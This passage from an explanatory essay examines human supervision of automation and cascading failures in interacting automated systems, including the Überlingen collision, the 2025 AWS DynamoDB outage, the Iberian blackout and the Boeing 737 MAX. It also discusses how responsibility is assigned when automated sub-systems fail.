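Vasta and Biondi counted a glance at the instrument panel as looking away from driving, although the panel shows what the automation is doing. Some of the change could therefore be good supervision. But drivers also looked more at other off-road areas (0.40) and less at the road and mirrors (0.62), so glances at the panel do not explain the whole result.

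Workload hardly differed between the two kinds of driving (0.04, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.15). This does not fit easily with Vasta and Biondi's favoured explanation that automation leaves drivers with too little to do, so they look elsewhere for stimulation. Perhaps the drivers had already filled their spare capacity when the researchers measured their workload. Experience may also matter, since the review describes research by Stapel and colleagues in which only drivers already used to the automation found it less demanding than driving by hand.

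The gaze result is the most reliable of the three because Vasta and Biondi found signs of publication bias in the research on workload and side tasks but not in the research on gaze. They left out studies that looked only at takeovers, so their figures measure where supervisors direct their attention, not how well supervisors take over when the automation stops.

### Taking back one sub-system

*Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021) recommends variable autonomy, in which a system's degree of autonomy can change during operation, anywhere between remote control by a human and full autonomy. The user can take or release control of a single sub-system and leave the rest as they are. Researchers call the automation "adaptable" if the human starts the change and "adaptive" if the machine does.

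Methnani and colleagues argue that having a human present does not guarantee control, because the person may lack information or have no influence over another critical part of the system. To build variable autonomy, designers have to specify what can be transferred between the operator and the system, in which circumstances, and what the operator must know and be able to do. Methnani and colleagues see this as a route to meaningful human control. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not test it on operators.

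The simulator that Vogl and colleagues used with army aviators shows one way to decide when adaptive automation should act. The researchers calculated in advance the workload of 192 possible combinations of activity in the four tasks. During a session, the program used these figures to estimate the workload of the past ten seconds, forecast the next five and pick the task whose removal would help the aviator most. It could make the forecast only because it had the session's script. A real aircraft would have to estimate workload from signals such as heart rate and pupil size, which are noisy and vary from person to person.

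Variable autonomy works only if the supervisor can see who or what controls each sub-system. If each can be manual or automatic, n sub-systems have 2ⁿ combinations, which is 16 for the aviators' four tasks and 1,024 for ten. Nobody can learn how 1,024 combinations behave, so designers have to limit which combinations are allowed or make each sub-system behave the same way whatever controls the others.

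The supervisor also needs to see how much the automation is doing to keep the process stable. In the earlier reactor example, someone who had watched only the storage tank's steady temperature could take over a process that was about to run away. A useful display would show how much cooling was in use, how much was in reserve and roughly how long the reserve would last.

Finally, the supervisor has to know what the remaining automation will do after the change. On flight 1951, a pilot pushed the thrust levers forward but did not take control of the thrust, because the autothrottle was still engaged and pulled them back. In a network, the sub-system that reacts may belong to another company, and the supervisor may have no display of it.

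Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies of automation that changed its level of help during a task. Performance was 0.35 standard deviations better than with fixed automation or manual control, and safety-related outcomes were 0.30 better. Workload was 0.50 lower and trust was 0.40 higher.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The confidence intervals for performance, safety and workload all extend exactly 0.25 to each side of the estimate, which is unlikely for three outcomes measured in different sets of studies. Johnson does not list the 35 studies or report how much their results varied. The comparison group also mixes fixed automation with manual control, and an improvement over manual control does not show that variable autonomy is better than fixed autonomy.

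The review shows how little researchers know about loss of skill. None of the 35 studies measured whether people kept their skills over the long term. Two tested manual performance after a period with automation. One found no difference between adaptive and fixed help, and the other found a slight decline after adaptive help. Bainbridge's argument about fading skills is convincing, but experiments of this kind have hardly tested it.

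### Can transparency make up for the losses?

If supervisors lose situation awareness as automation increases, a more transparent display might restore it. A direct test would need low and high autonomy, each with an opaque and a transparent display, and automation that failed without warning. With F as performance after the failure, the amount of the loss that transparency offsets is

[F(low, opaque) − F(high, opaque)] − [F(low, transparent) − F(high, transparent)].

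Suppose that with an opaque display, people recover from 80% of failures at low autonomy and 50% at high autonomy, a loss of 30 percentage points. If a transparent display changed these figures to 85% and 70%, the loss would shrink to 15 points. If it changed them to 90% and 60%, people would do better at both levels, but the loss would still be 30 points. Evidence that transparency helps in general is therefore not enough to show that it reduces the loss from higher autonomy.

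None of the experiments described so far combines all these parts. The vehicle-selection experiments varied the display, but mostly with an aid that made the same kind of recommendation throughout. Vogl and colleagues varied both the display and the handovers, but their automation performed steadily at about 80% and never suddenly failed. Johnson concludes that adaptive automation works better when it is transparent, but reports no figures for this comparison.

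The closest evidence comes from the 2014 meta-analysis, which tested whether clearer displays of the automation explained why some experiments found smaller losses than others. It found no such relation, but it included too few experiments to rule one out.

The claim is therefore an inference from two sets of results: more autonomy tends to lower situation awareness, and transparency often raises it. But the two effects may involve different kinds of knowledge. For example, a display that explains why the automation recommended a manoeuvre may not help a pilot who has lost track of the aircraft's height.

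A more serious doubt is that if people lose track because they no longer choose their own actions, showing them more information will not make up for that. The aviators understood the situation better when they decided on the handovers themselves, whichever display they used, which fits this explanation. This evidence is also indirect, because nobody tested what they would have done in a failure.

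Until someone runs the full experiment, the safer design is to leave some real decisions during normal work to any supervisor who may have to take over, and to give that person a clear display. This reduces routine performance somewhat, so it is worthwhile only where a person could take over in time. Spain's operators had 80 seconds to stop a voltage collapse, so an automatic fallback would have helped them more than extra practice at switching reactors by hand.

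## What goes wrong when automated sub-systems act on one another?

A supervisor who takes back control of one sub-system still has to deal with what all the others do. Engineers usually test a sub-system alone or in a simulated environment, and two sub-systems that have each passed every such test can still cause problems when they run together.

### How sound parts make an unsafe whole

Sharing one variable can be enough. Suppose an air-conditioning unit measures a room's temperature once a minute and corrects 80% of the error. An error of 10 degrees shrinks to 2 degrees, then to 0.4. The building's owner adds identical units as backups, and each responds to the whole error. With n units, the error e changes each minute according to

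e(next) = (1 − 0.8n) · e(now).

With two units, each round of corrections multiplies the temperature error by −0.6, so the room overshoots but settles. With three, the factor is −1.4, so an error of 10 degrees becomes −14, then almost 20. The swings grow until the equipment reaches its limits, even though no unit is faulty.

Delay makes this worse. If the readings are a minute old, the error follows

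e(next) = e(now) − 0.8n · e(previous).

One unit still settles, though slowly. Two units, which were stable with fresh readings, now produce swings that grow by about 26% a minute.

Stale information can also do harm in a single step. A program checks that an action is safe, then acts after another program has changed the conditions. In a tightly coupled network, where each part's output immediately becomes the next part's input, a mistake spreads before anyone can isolate it. Spare stock, spare capacity or a pause between steps would loosen the coupling.

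### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both tightly coupled and complex, meaning that their parts can interact in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand. He called these accidents "normal" because they come from the system's structure, not because they are frequent. Better parts and more careful people will therefore not eliminate them.

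Perrow also doubted that extra safety devices would help much. They add parts that can interact, and organisations often use them to run the system closer to its limits. An airline with collision warnings may fly its planes closer together or in worse weather, which offsets some of the added safety.

Research on high-reliability organisations raises a serious objection to Perrow's view (Weyer and Reineke, 2005, *Creating Order in Hybrid Systems*). Some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems for years with very few accidents. Researchers such as Todd LaPorte and Paula Consolini credit intensive training, a strong safety culture and the freedom of people on the spot to depart from routine in an emergency. If they are right, a system's structure makes accidents possible but not inevitable.

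The two sides are hard to test against each other because a record without disasters is consistent with both. An organisation with a 1% chance of a disaster each year has a 74% chance of avoiding one for 30 years. The objection weakens Perrow's strongest claim, but its remedy depends on people having time to improvise, and automated sub-systems often leave them very little.

### The collision at Überlingen

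On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on board died. The two aircraft had been flying at 36,000 feet on tracks that crossed at right angles, and an air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for both.

Both aircraft carried TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. TCAS estimates the time to a collision from the distance between two aircraft and their closing speed. At 10 nautical miles and about 710 knots, the estimate is 51 seconds. TCAS first warns the crews of traffic. If the danger remains, the two units exchange signals so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

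The controller was working alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Technicians were working on the radar system, which had removed the visual conflict warning from his screens without his knowledge. They had also switched off the main telephone system, and the backup had a fault. He was guiding a delayed Airbus to Friedrichshafen from a second workstation, on another radio frequency. The timeline comes from the German accident investigators, in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

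| Time (UTC) | Seconds left | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21:33:24 | 128 | An alarm alerts a controller in Karlsruhe, who cannot reach Zurich by telephone |
| 21:33:49 | 103 | Last moment at which a normal descent would preserve the required separation |
| 21:34:42 | 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | 43 | The Zurich controller starts instructing the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | 36 | The Tupolev's crew begin to descend; TCAS instructs them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend |
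| 21:34:59 | 33 | A Tupolev copilot points out the instruction to climb; the pilot in command replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 21:35:03 | 29 | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 21:35:10 | 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing's crew to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | 13 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear it |
| 21:35:24 | 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev's crew to climb faster |
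| 21:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

Either the controller or TCAS would probably have prevented the collision alone. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, although late, would have prevented it if TCAS had not reacted. It also assumed that the Tupolev's crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. TCAS assigned the descent to the Boeing because the Boeing was about 50 feet lower. The controller could not have known this when he told the Tupolev to descend.

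The controller also could not see the advice after TCAS gave it, because the equipment did not send it to the ground. He depended on a radio call from the Boeing's crew. That call came 23 seconds after the advice, partly because the captain was alone at the controls and the frequency was busy, and it coincided with a call from the Airbus. The controller's radar could not have shown the Boeing's descent before 21:35:12, and BFU thought it unlikely that he could still have worked out a safe instruction at that point.

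The Tupolev's crew knew about both orders but did not consider that the Boeing's crew would have received the opposite order from TCAS. The controller also told the Tupolev's crew that the Boeing was ahead to their right, when it was to their left.

TCAS could reverse its advice if a crew did the opposite of what it had instructed. Weyer and Reineke could not establish why this did not happen, but BFU lists the conditions for a reversal, one of which was that the aircraft already had to be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. Two aircraft descending together at similar rates do not meet this condition. The designers set it because frequent reversals would have destroyed pilots' trust in the system.

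### Central and local control

Weyer and Reineke see two incompatible ways of organising safety at Überlingen. Air traffic control relies on a central controller who has an overview and gives orders, while TCAS works locally, with the units on two aircraft coordinating directly. Nothing connected the two systems, so a pilot had a few seconds to choose which to ignore. Automation had taken over the decision to climb or descend but left the pilot with this harder one. They conclude that aviation can rely on central control or on local self-organisation, but not on both at once.

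Air traffic control and TCAS can coexist if everyone knows when authority passes from one to the other, since a controller normally separates aircraft minutes ahead and TCAS acts only in the last minute. In 2002 the rules did not make this clear. The Tupolev's manual described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding collisions, but it also prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS advice. The international rules left room for pilots to use their own judgement, and the TCAS manufacturer called its product a "backup" to air traffic control, which a pilot could easily take to mean that the controller came first.

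BFU recommended that pilots be required to follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. According to Code7700, a website for pilots, the International Civil Aviation Organization has since adopted that priority. A later version of the TCAS software, 7.1, can also reverse its instructions when two aircraft climb or descend together within 100 feet of each other.

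The investigators also wanted TCAS to send its advice to controllers automatically. At Überlingen, the advice would have reached the controller too late to prevent the first instruction to descend, but it might have prevented the second, which reinforced the Tupolev crew's decision to descend. The priority rule works even when the controller doesn't know about the advice, provided that both crews follow the rule.

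### Conflicts between applications in a radio network

TCAS and the air traffic controller gave opposite orders about the same quantity, the Tupolev's vertical speed. Mobile network engineers would call this a direct conflict. They need terms for such conflicts because of Open RAN, an approach to building the radio part of mobile networks from compatible products by different companies. In Open RAN, a network operator can install several control applications on one software controller. Each application reads measurements from the base stations and changes their settings, sometimes within a fraction of a second.

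In a direct conflict, two applications set the same parameter to different values. In an indirect conflict, they set different parameters that affect the same outcome. For example, changing either an antenna's tilt or the threshold for handing a phone over to the next cell moves the boundary between the two cells. In an implicit conflict, one application worsens another's results through a dependence that nobody had identified.

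Suppose two neighbouring cells, A and B, can each carry 100 megabits per second. A is carrying 60 and B 20. An energy-saving application switches off any cell carrying less than 25 if its neighbour has room for the traffic. A throughput application switches a cell back on when its neighbour carries more than 75, then moves traffic to it until the neighbour is down to 60.

The energy-saving application switches off B, and A's traffic rises to 80. The throughput application therefore switches B back on and moves 20 back to it. The cells are back where they started, and the cycle repeats. Users may notice an interruption at every switch, and the network saves little energy.

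The cycle ends if the energy-saving application switches off B only when the combined traffic is at most 75. At 60 and 20 both cells stay on, while on a quiet night with 40 and 20, B can be switched off. But the energy-saving application then needs the other application's threshold, which another company may have chosen and may change in the next update.

The conflict becomes indirect if the two applications change different settings. For example, the energy-saving application might lower B's transmission power instead of switching B off. Phones at the edge of B then move to A because A's signal is now stronger. When A becomes crowded, the throughput application adjusts the handover threshold to send them back to B, where the weaker signal gives them a slower connection.

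An implicit conflict can arise when a third application has learned from past data where calls tend to drop. When the energy-saving application changes which cells are on, it also changes where calls drop. The third application keeps adjusting cells that no longer need it, and its developers may spend weeks looking for a fault in their own software.

Direct conflicts are the easiest to detect, because the controller can compare commands before executing them. It can also lock a parameter for a while after one application has changed it. To detect an indirect conflict, the controller needs a map of which settings affect which outcomes. It usually also has to check measurements after a change and undo the change if the measurements get worse. An implicit conflict is, by definition, missing from the map. Engineers can look for unexplained drops in performance or test applications together beforehand,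 but with 20 applications there are 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three to test.

Once a conflict is detected, the network still needs a rule for resolving it. Suppose transmission powers of 10, 20 and 40 watts give users 70, 85 and 95 megabits per second. The energy-saving application requests 10 watts and the throughput application requests 40. Giving one application priority ignores the other's goal completely. Averaging the requests gives 25 watts, whose only justification is that it is midway between them. A better rule is to use the lowest of the three powers that gives users at least 80 megabits per second, which is 20 watts. Someone at the network operator has to set that minimum speed, because neither application has the information needed to weigh electricity use against speed.

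### Amazon's empty address record

Programs with the same goal can also interfere with each other. Late on 19 October 2025, many online services lost their connection to the Amazon Web Services database DynamoDB in the Northern Virginia region. The database's entry in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into the numerical addresses computers use, had become empty.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* describes two kinds of program that maintained these entries. A DNS Planner monitored the machines that distribute traffic and regularly produced new plans listing which ones to use. Three DNS Enactors applied the plans. They worked independently in separate zones so that updates would continue if one failed.

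With invented plan numbers, the failure went like this:

1. Enactor A picks up plan 100, checks once that it is newer than the plan in force, and starts to update the entries. Unusual delays slow it down.
2. The Planner keeps producing plans. Enactor B picks up plan 120 and quickly applies it to every entry.
3. Enactor A reaches the main entry for the region and overwrites plan 120 with plan 100. Its check is now out of date, and it does not repeat it.
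4. Enactor B has finished and deletes all plans much older than 120. These include plan 100, which is now in force for the main entry.

The deletion removed every address from the entry. Redundancy did not prevent this because it protected the system only against an Enactor that stopped, and this one was late. The deletion also left the records in an inconsistent state that stopped all the Enactors from applying further plans, so the automation could not repair the error.

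A common safeguard is to make the check and the update a single operation, which fails if a newer plan is already in force. Another is to forbid deleting any plan in use. Here the first would have kept plan 120 in force, and the second would have left an old list of addresses, many of which might still have worked. Amazon has promised to fix the fault and add protections against incorrect plans, but its summary does not describe these protections or explain why Enactor A was so slow.

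The outage began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers identified the DNS entry as the cause after 50 minutes and had restored all the DNS information by 2:25 a.m. By then, the failure had spread to the system that manages Amazon's physical servers, which keeps a "lease" on each server and uses DynamoDB to renew it. Many leases had run out, so Amazon could not start new virtual servers on those machines.

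When DynamoDB came back, the lease manager tried to renew a huge number of leases at once. Requests expired before it could complete them, and new attempts joined the queue. Suppose, for illustration, that such a manager handles 100 requests a second, does not skip expired ones, and lets each request expire after five minutes. It can clear a queue of 30,000 before the requests expire. If 90,000 are waiting, the other 60,000 expire and their replacements join the back of the queue. The manager then spends ten minutes on the expired requests, by which time the replacements have expired too, so it never catches up.

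Amazon had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m., after trying several other measures, engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting the lease managers, which emptied the queues. The managers had renewed the leases by 5:28 a.m.

New virtual servers then came into service before their network settings had reached them. Automatic health checks failed even where the equipment was healthy, so the load balancers, which spread traffic over many machines, lost capacity. When the next check succeeded, the equipment returned to service. This repeated removal and return overloaded the health-check system and triggered further automatic removals. At 9:36 a.m., engineers switched off automatic failover, the function that was taking capacity out of service, and the connection errors stopped. According to AWS, the event ended at 2:20 p.m., more than 14 hours after it began.

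Amazon has since switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it fixes them. It could do this because it owned them all.

### The Iberian cascade

The parts that brought down the Spanish and Portuguese grids on 28 April 2025 belonged to many companies and households, so nobody could switch them off. Each plant that disconnected raised the voltage for the plants still connected.

The operators had already used some of their safety margin to damp two oscillations. From 12:03 to 12:08 p.m. the grid oscillated 0.63 times a second, which investigators traced to power electronics in southern Spain. From 12:19 to 12:22 p.m. large parts of the European grid swung against each other in a slower oscillation. The damping measures raised the voltage because they left transmission lines lightly loaded, and a lightly loaded line produces more reactive power than it absorbs. In radio-network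 terms, this was an indirect conflict between damping and voltage control.

Power Magazine's account of the final report and ENTSO-E's briefing give the rest of the sequence:

| Time | What happened | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large wind and solar plants reduce output by about 500 MW, and small ones by 208 MW; net demand in local grids rises by about 317 MW | Plants absorb less reactive power, and the load on some transmission lines falls |
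| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation | The plants behind it stop absorbing reactive power |
| 12:33:16 to 12:33:18 | Another 727 MW and then 928 MW disconnect | The same happens over a much wider area |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe | Automatic defences disconnect pumps and consumers, but the collapse continues |
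| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | Only a direct-current line to France remains |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current line disconnects | The peninsula is isolated |

A rough model shows why such a cascade can seem to come from nowhere. Suppose each megawatt that disconnects raises the voltage enough to disconnect another g megawatts. The total loss from one megawatt is then

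1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g), if g is below 1.

At g = 0.5 the loss doubles, and at g = 0.9 it grows tenfold. At 1 or more, the losses continue until nothing is left to disconnect. Spain's high operating voltage raised g because even a small rise reached the trip settings of many relays. Plants that absorbed more reactive power as the voltage rose would have lowered it. Each of the three recorded losses (355, 727 and 928 MW) was larger than the one before. This is consistent with a g above 1, but three figures from different regions are not enough to establish its value.

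The automatic defences worked as designed, but they were designed for a different danger, a shortage of generation, which lowers the grid's frequency. Disconnecting consumers is the right response to a shortage, but it does not lower the voltage and can raise it, because consumers' equipment also absorbs reactive power. The panel's simulations showed that larger reactive power margins could have prevented the cascade. More inertia, the resistance to frequency changes that heavy spinning generators provide, would not have kept Iberia synchronised with the rest of Europe.

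The official scale for classifying grid incidents did not fit this kind of failure, because it counts high voltage as a violation only after more than 30 seconds. According to the extract from the final report in the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), Spain's voltage exceeded 110% of its nominal value for only 16 seconds. Under the scale, Spain therefore had no high-voltage violation, even though high voltage caused the blackout.

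The operators could not see most rooftop solar systems, and they also had less help from the larger plants than their plans assumed. Red Eléctrica (2025) states that its daily calculations always assume generators meet their obligations. The panel found that several large conventional generators had delivered the required reactive power less than 75% of the time, and that the rules imposed no financial penalty for this. EPRI (2025), an American electricity research institute, notes that Spain had for many years required renewable plants to be able to control voltage but had not used this ability.

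WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April* (2026) quotes the panel's warning that poorly synchronised clocks make the exact order of many events hard to determine, and that its list of disconnections may be incomplete. This uncertainty affects the details of the cascade more than its cause, since the main disconnections and the rise in voltage are well documented.

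### Would better visibility have been enough?

| Situation | Who needed to see what | Time to use it | Would that have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Überlingen, before the TCAS advice | The Zurich controller: that the aircraft were converging | Up to about two minutes | Very probably |
| Überlingen, after the TCAS advice | The controller: what TCAS had advised | Less than 36 seconds | Doubtful |
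| The two radio applications | The energy-saving application: the other's threshold | Until the next switch | Yes, if its rule used the threshold |
| Amazon's empty record | Enactor A: that a newer plan was in force | The moment of the update | Yes, if it then rejected its own plan |
| Amazon's recovery | Engineers: which queues and checks were failing | Hours | No, they also had to override the automation |
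| Spain before 12:32 | Grid operators: how much reactive power they could really count on | Possibly hours | Only with reserves to call on |
| Spain after 12:32 | Power plants: the voltage at their own terminals | Seconds | No, they also needed a rule that let them respond |

At Überlingen, the controller in Karlsruhe received an alarm more than two minutes before the collision, but Zurich was responsible for the aircraft, and he spent that time trying to telephone the controller there. Technicians had disabled the visual warning in Zurich, which would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. BFU considered this ample time for the Zurich controller to separate the aircraft, and TCAS would then never have become active.

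Information that an update was outdated had to reach Amazon's Enactors as they applied it, because no engineer could have watched hundreds of thousands of DNS records and stopped that one update. Afterwards, engineers needed different information to work out which automatic functions were helping the recovery and which were prolonging it.

Spain's case gives the weakest support for better displays. ENTSO-E dates the first significant voltage variations to 10:30, so operators who had known their true reserves might have used the next two hours to bring more voltage control online. From 12:32, however, they had too little time for any display to help. The plants could measure the rising voltage, but most renewable plants had instructions to ignore it.

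The cases only partly support Perrow's claim that such accidents are inevitable. A clear priority rule, a repeated check and automatic voltage control would each have interrupted one of the accidents, and all three were technically possible beforehand. But TCAS, the redundant Enactors and the overvoltage relays were also safeguards, and each contributed to one of the accidents. Designers would do well to test any new safeguard together with the existing ones before adding it, including when messages arrive late and when neighbouring systems do the opposite of what they should.

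## Who should answer when an automated sub-system fails?

At Überlingen, the Boeing's crew followed a TCAS instruction to descend, and their descent helped cause the collision. Few people would blame them. Deciding who should answer for an accident takes more than finding its causes, and automation makes this harder because many of the causes are rules that somebody else wrote years earlier.

### Knowledge and control

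Aristotle held that people deserve praise or blame only for voluntary actions, which they cause themselves and perform knowingly. In *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems*, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2018) note that this view still underlies many modern theories of responsibility, which require both control and knowledge. Ignorance is not always an excuse, because someone who should have checked but did not is negligent.

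Operators know less about what a sub-system might do when its workings are opaque. The pilots of Turkish Airlines flight 1951 knew that an altimeter was faulty, but their manuals did not explain that the fault could close the throttles. Operators also have less control over a sub-system that acts autonomously. For example, a relay can trip within a fraction of a second, before anyone can stop it.

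A person may have the information to recognise a failure but no control over it, or the reverse. An operator may see a voltage collapse clearly on a display but have no time to stop it. A driver who can brake at any moment may not realise that the car has failed to detect a pedestrian. The operator needs more time, or a faster machine for which somebody else is responsible, and the driver needs better information.

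### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap" because their makers cannot predict what the machines will do after learning from new data, and their users cannot control them closely enough. On this view, it would be unjust to blame either group, and blaming the machine makes little sense.

Porter and colleagues divide the gap into a loss of control over what a system can do and a loss of understanding of how it reaches its decisions. They point out that conventional safety approval relies on testing one car of a type thoroughly and assuming that the rest will behave the same way. If each car keeps learning after it leaves the factory, the cars begin to behave differently, and approval of the type guarantees less about any one of them. After an accident, engineers may also be unable to tell a design error from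 a learning error.

Other philosophers reply that there is no responsibility gap. They treat the machine as a subordinate in a joint activity that people start, supervise and can end. People chose to build it and put it into service, and if they knew that they could not predict its behaviour, they knew something important about the risk. They can therefore be answerable for a particular failure they did not foresee, as a dog's owner can be for a bite.

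This reply is largely convincing for one machine with one owner. If the risk was unreasonable, the people who accepted it are to blame for doing so. If it was reasonable and they took proper precautions, the harm may be nobody's fault, like a rare side effect of a well-tested medicine. Somebody still owes the victims an explanation and compensation, but no blame is left unassigned.

It is harder to hold people responsible for the automated systems they chose when those systems are in a network, because people may have chosen every part without anyone choosing the combination. When an energy-saving application and a throughput application keep switching the same radio cell off and on, the network operator at least decided to install both. But nobody decided on the full set of relays, solar panels and power stations connected to the Spanish grid on 28 April 2025. The people who wrote the connection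 rules came closest, but they could not have known every setting.

### Many hands

Matthias's argument depends on learning, but most of the failures described so far involved ordinary rules and software. These failures raise the older "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a result that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains that dividing tasks among many people and institutions obscures the link between one person's action and the person harmed.

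In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum, who studies the ethics of technology, listed four barriers to accountability in computing: "many hands" (the involvement of many people in one system), treating software bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without accepting liability for it. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in at least six accidents in the 1980s. Several programmers and executives had helped bring it into hospitals, which made it hard to identify what each of them was responsible for.

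In a true responsibility gap, nobody had enough control, so further investigation will not find a culprit. In a problem of many hands, several people had some control, and each can truthfully say that others did too. An investigator can then make progress by asking what each person knew and what they could have changed with reasonable effort.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the public tends to blame the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control, rather than spread the blame among everyone involved. Elish calls this operator a moral crumple zone because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

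One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight computers dropped their usual protection against stalling. One pilot raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. The angle between the wings and the airflow became so extreme that the computer treated the readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. Neither pilot could feel through his own control stick what the other was doing.

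French investigators named the crew's responses and training and the feedback from the aircraft among the causes, but American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that this type of sensor could ice up and had begun replacing it, though not yet on this aircraft.

Elish traces part of the problem to certification. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If an accident results from how the pilot and autopilot interact, the autopilot has therefore met its standard, and only the pilot can be found to have failed.

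Something similar happened in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had misclassified her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault but that the safety driver might face charges. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber.

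The Therac-25 was an exception, because blame fell on its manufacturer. Elish gives two reasons. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the software error. The technicians' only sign of a malfunction was also their patients' complaints of pain. In the other cases, the operators could see at least some of the trouble. Operators who can see part of a failure can therefore receive more blame than those who can't see it at all.

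Elish examined a few famous accidents and mainly American press coverage, so the article does not show how often moral crumple zones occur. Applying the term also requires judging separately how much control the operator had. The crew of flight 447 were still above 30,000 feet more than a minute after the trouble began, and lowering the nose is the standard recovery from a stall, so some criticism of them may be fair, even though the cockpit made their task much harder.

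### The Boeing 737 MAX

Blame for the Boeing 737 MAX crashes moved from the crews to the manufacturer and the regulator. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with a flight-control function called MCAS. If a sensor showed too steep an angle between the wings and the airflow while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. A pilot could counter MCAS with the electric trim switches, which also moved the tail, but MCAS could start again five seconds later.

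Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals with the agreement of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The company wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from older 737s without simulator training. Its safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement of the tail as a familiar fault and respond within about four seconds. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result catastrophic.

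A cockpit alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft, because the software enabled it only on those with an optional display. Boeing discovered this in 2017 but did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the first crash.

On flight 610, the sensor feeding MCAS read about 21 degrees too high. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, then handed over to the first officer, who countered it less strongly. A different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the day before, with a third pilot in the cockpit. They switched off the electric trim and landed safely, but did not record in their log that they had switched it off.

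Grote, Parker and Crowston describe the pilots in the crashes as unable to override flawed software (*Taming Artificial Intelligence*). This is slightly simplified, because the earlier crew did override it. But only one of the three crews who encountered the fault in service recovered, which is a poor record for a function whose safety depended on the pilots.

Boeing at first drew attention to the crews, and its chief executive said in April 2019 that in some cases they had not completely followed the procedures. Indonesian investigators later listed nine contributing factors, including the single sensor, the missing information, Boeing's assumptions about pilots, maintenance and the crew's coordination. The House committee put most of the blame on Boeing, for its assumptions and its concealment, and on the FAA, which had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. The US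 accident investigation board accepted that MCAS was a cause of the Ethiopian crash but objected that Ethiopia's final report included too little about how the pilots handled the thrust and the trim.

A second crash within five months probably did much to shift the blame, because it was harder to fault two crews from different airlines than one. The inquiries also obtained internal documents, which showed what Boeing had known and when.

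The MCAS case was not a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, because MCAS did not learn and Boeing understood and controlled it. But Boeing's safety analysis relied on pilots who did not know that MCAS existed.

### Two ways to count responsibility

Two groups of researchers have tried to express responsibility as a number. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from the idea that an action causes an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. This test breaks down when there are more causes than necessary. If a candidate wins 11–0, no single vote made a difference, yet the votes together decided the result. They therefore define the degree of responsibility as

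1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the action became decisive. In the 11–0 vote, five other people would have to switch sides to make it 6–5, so each voter scores 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each of the six winning voters scores 1.

The formula also applies to a power grid. Suppose eleven plants disconnect, and losing any six would have been enough to cause a blackout. Each plant then scores 1/6. If only six had disconnected, each would have scored 1 for the same blackout. Those six scores add up to 6, so the scores are not shares of a whole. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) also warns that the measure does not behave like a probability.

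The score is more useful for finding weak points in a system that works. If the system cannot run without a component, that component scores 1. If any one of three components is enough, each scores 1/3, and the system can survive losing any two. Designers who want fault tolerance should therefore look for components with high scores.

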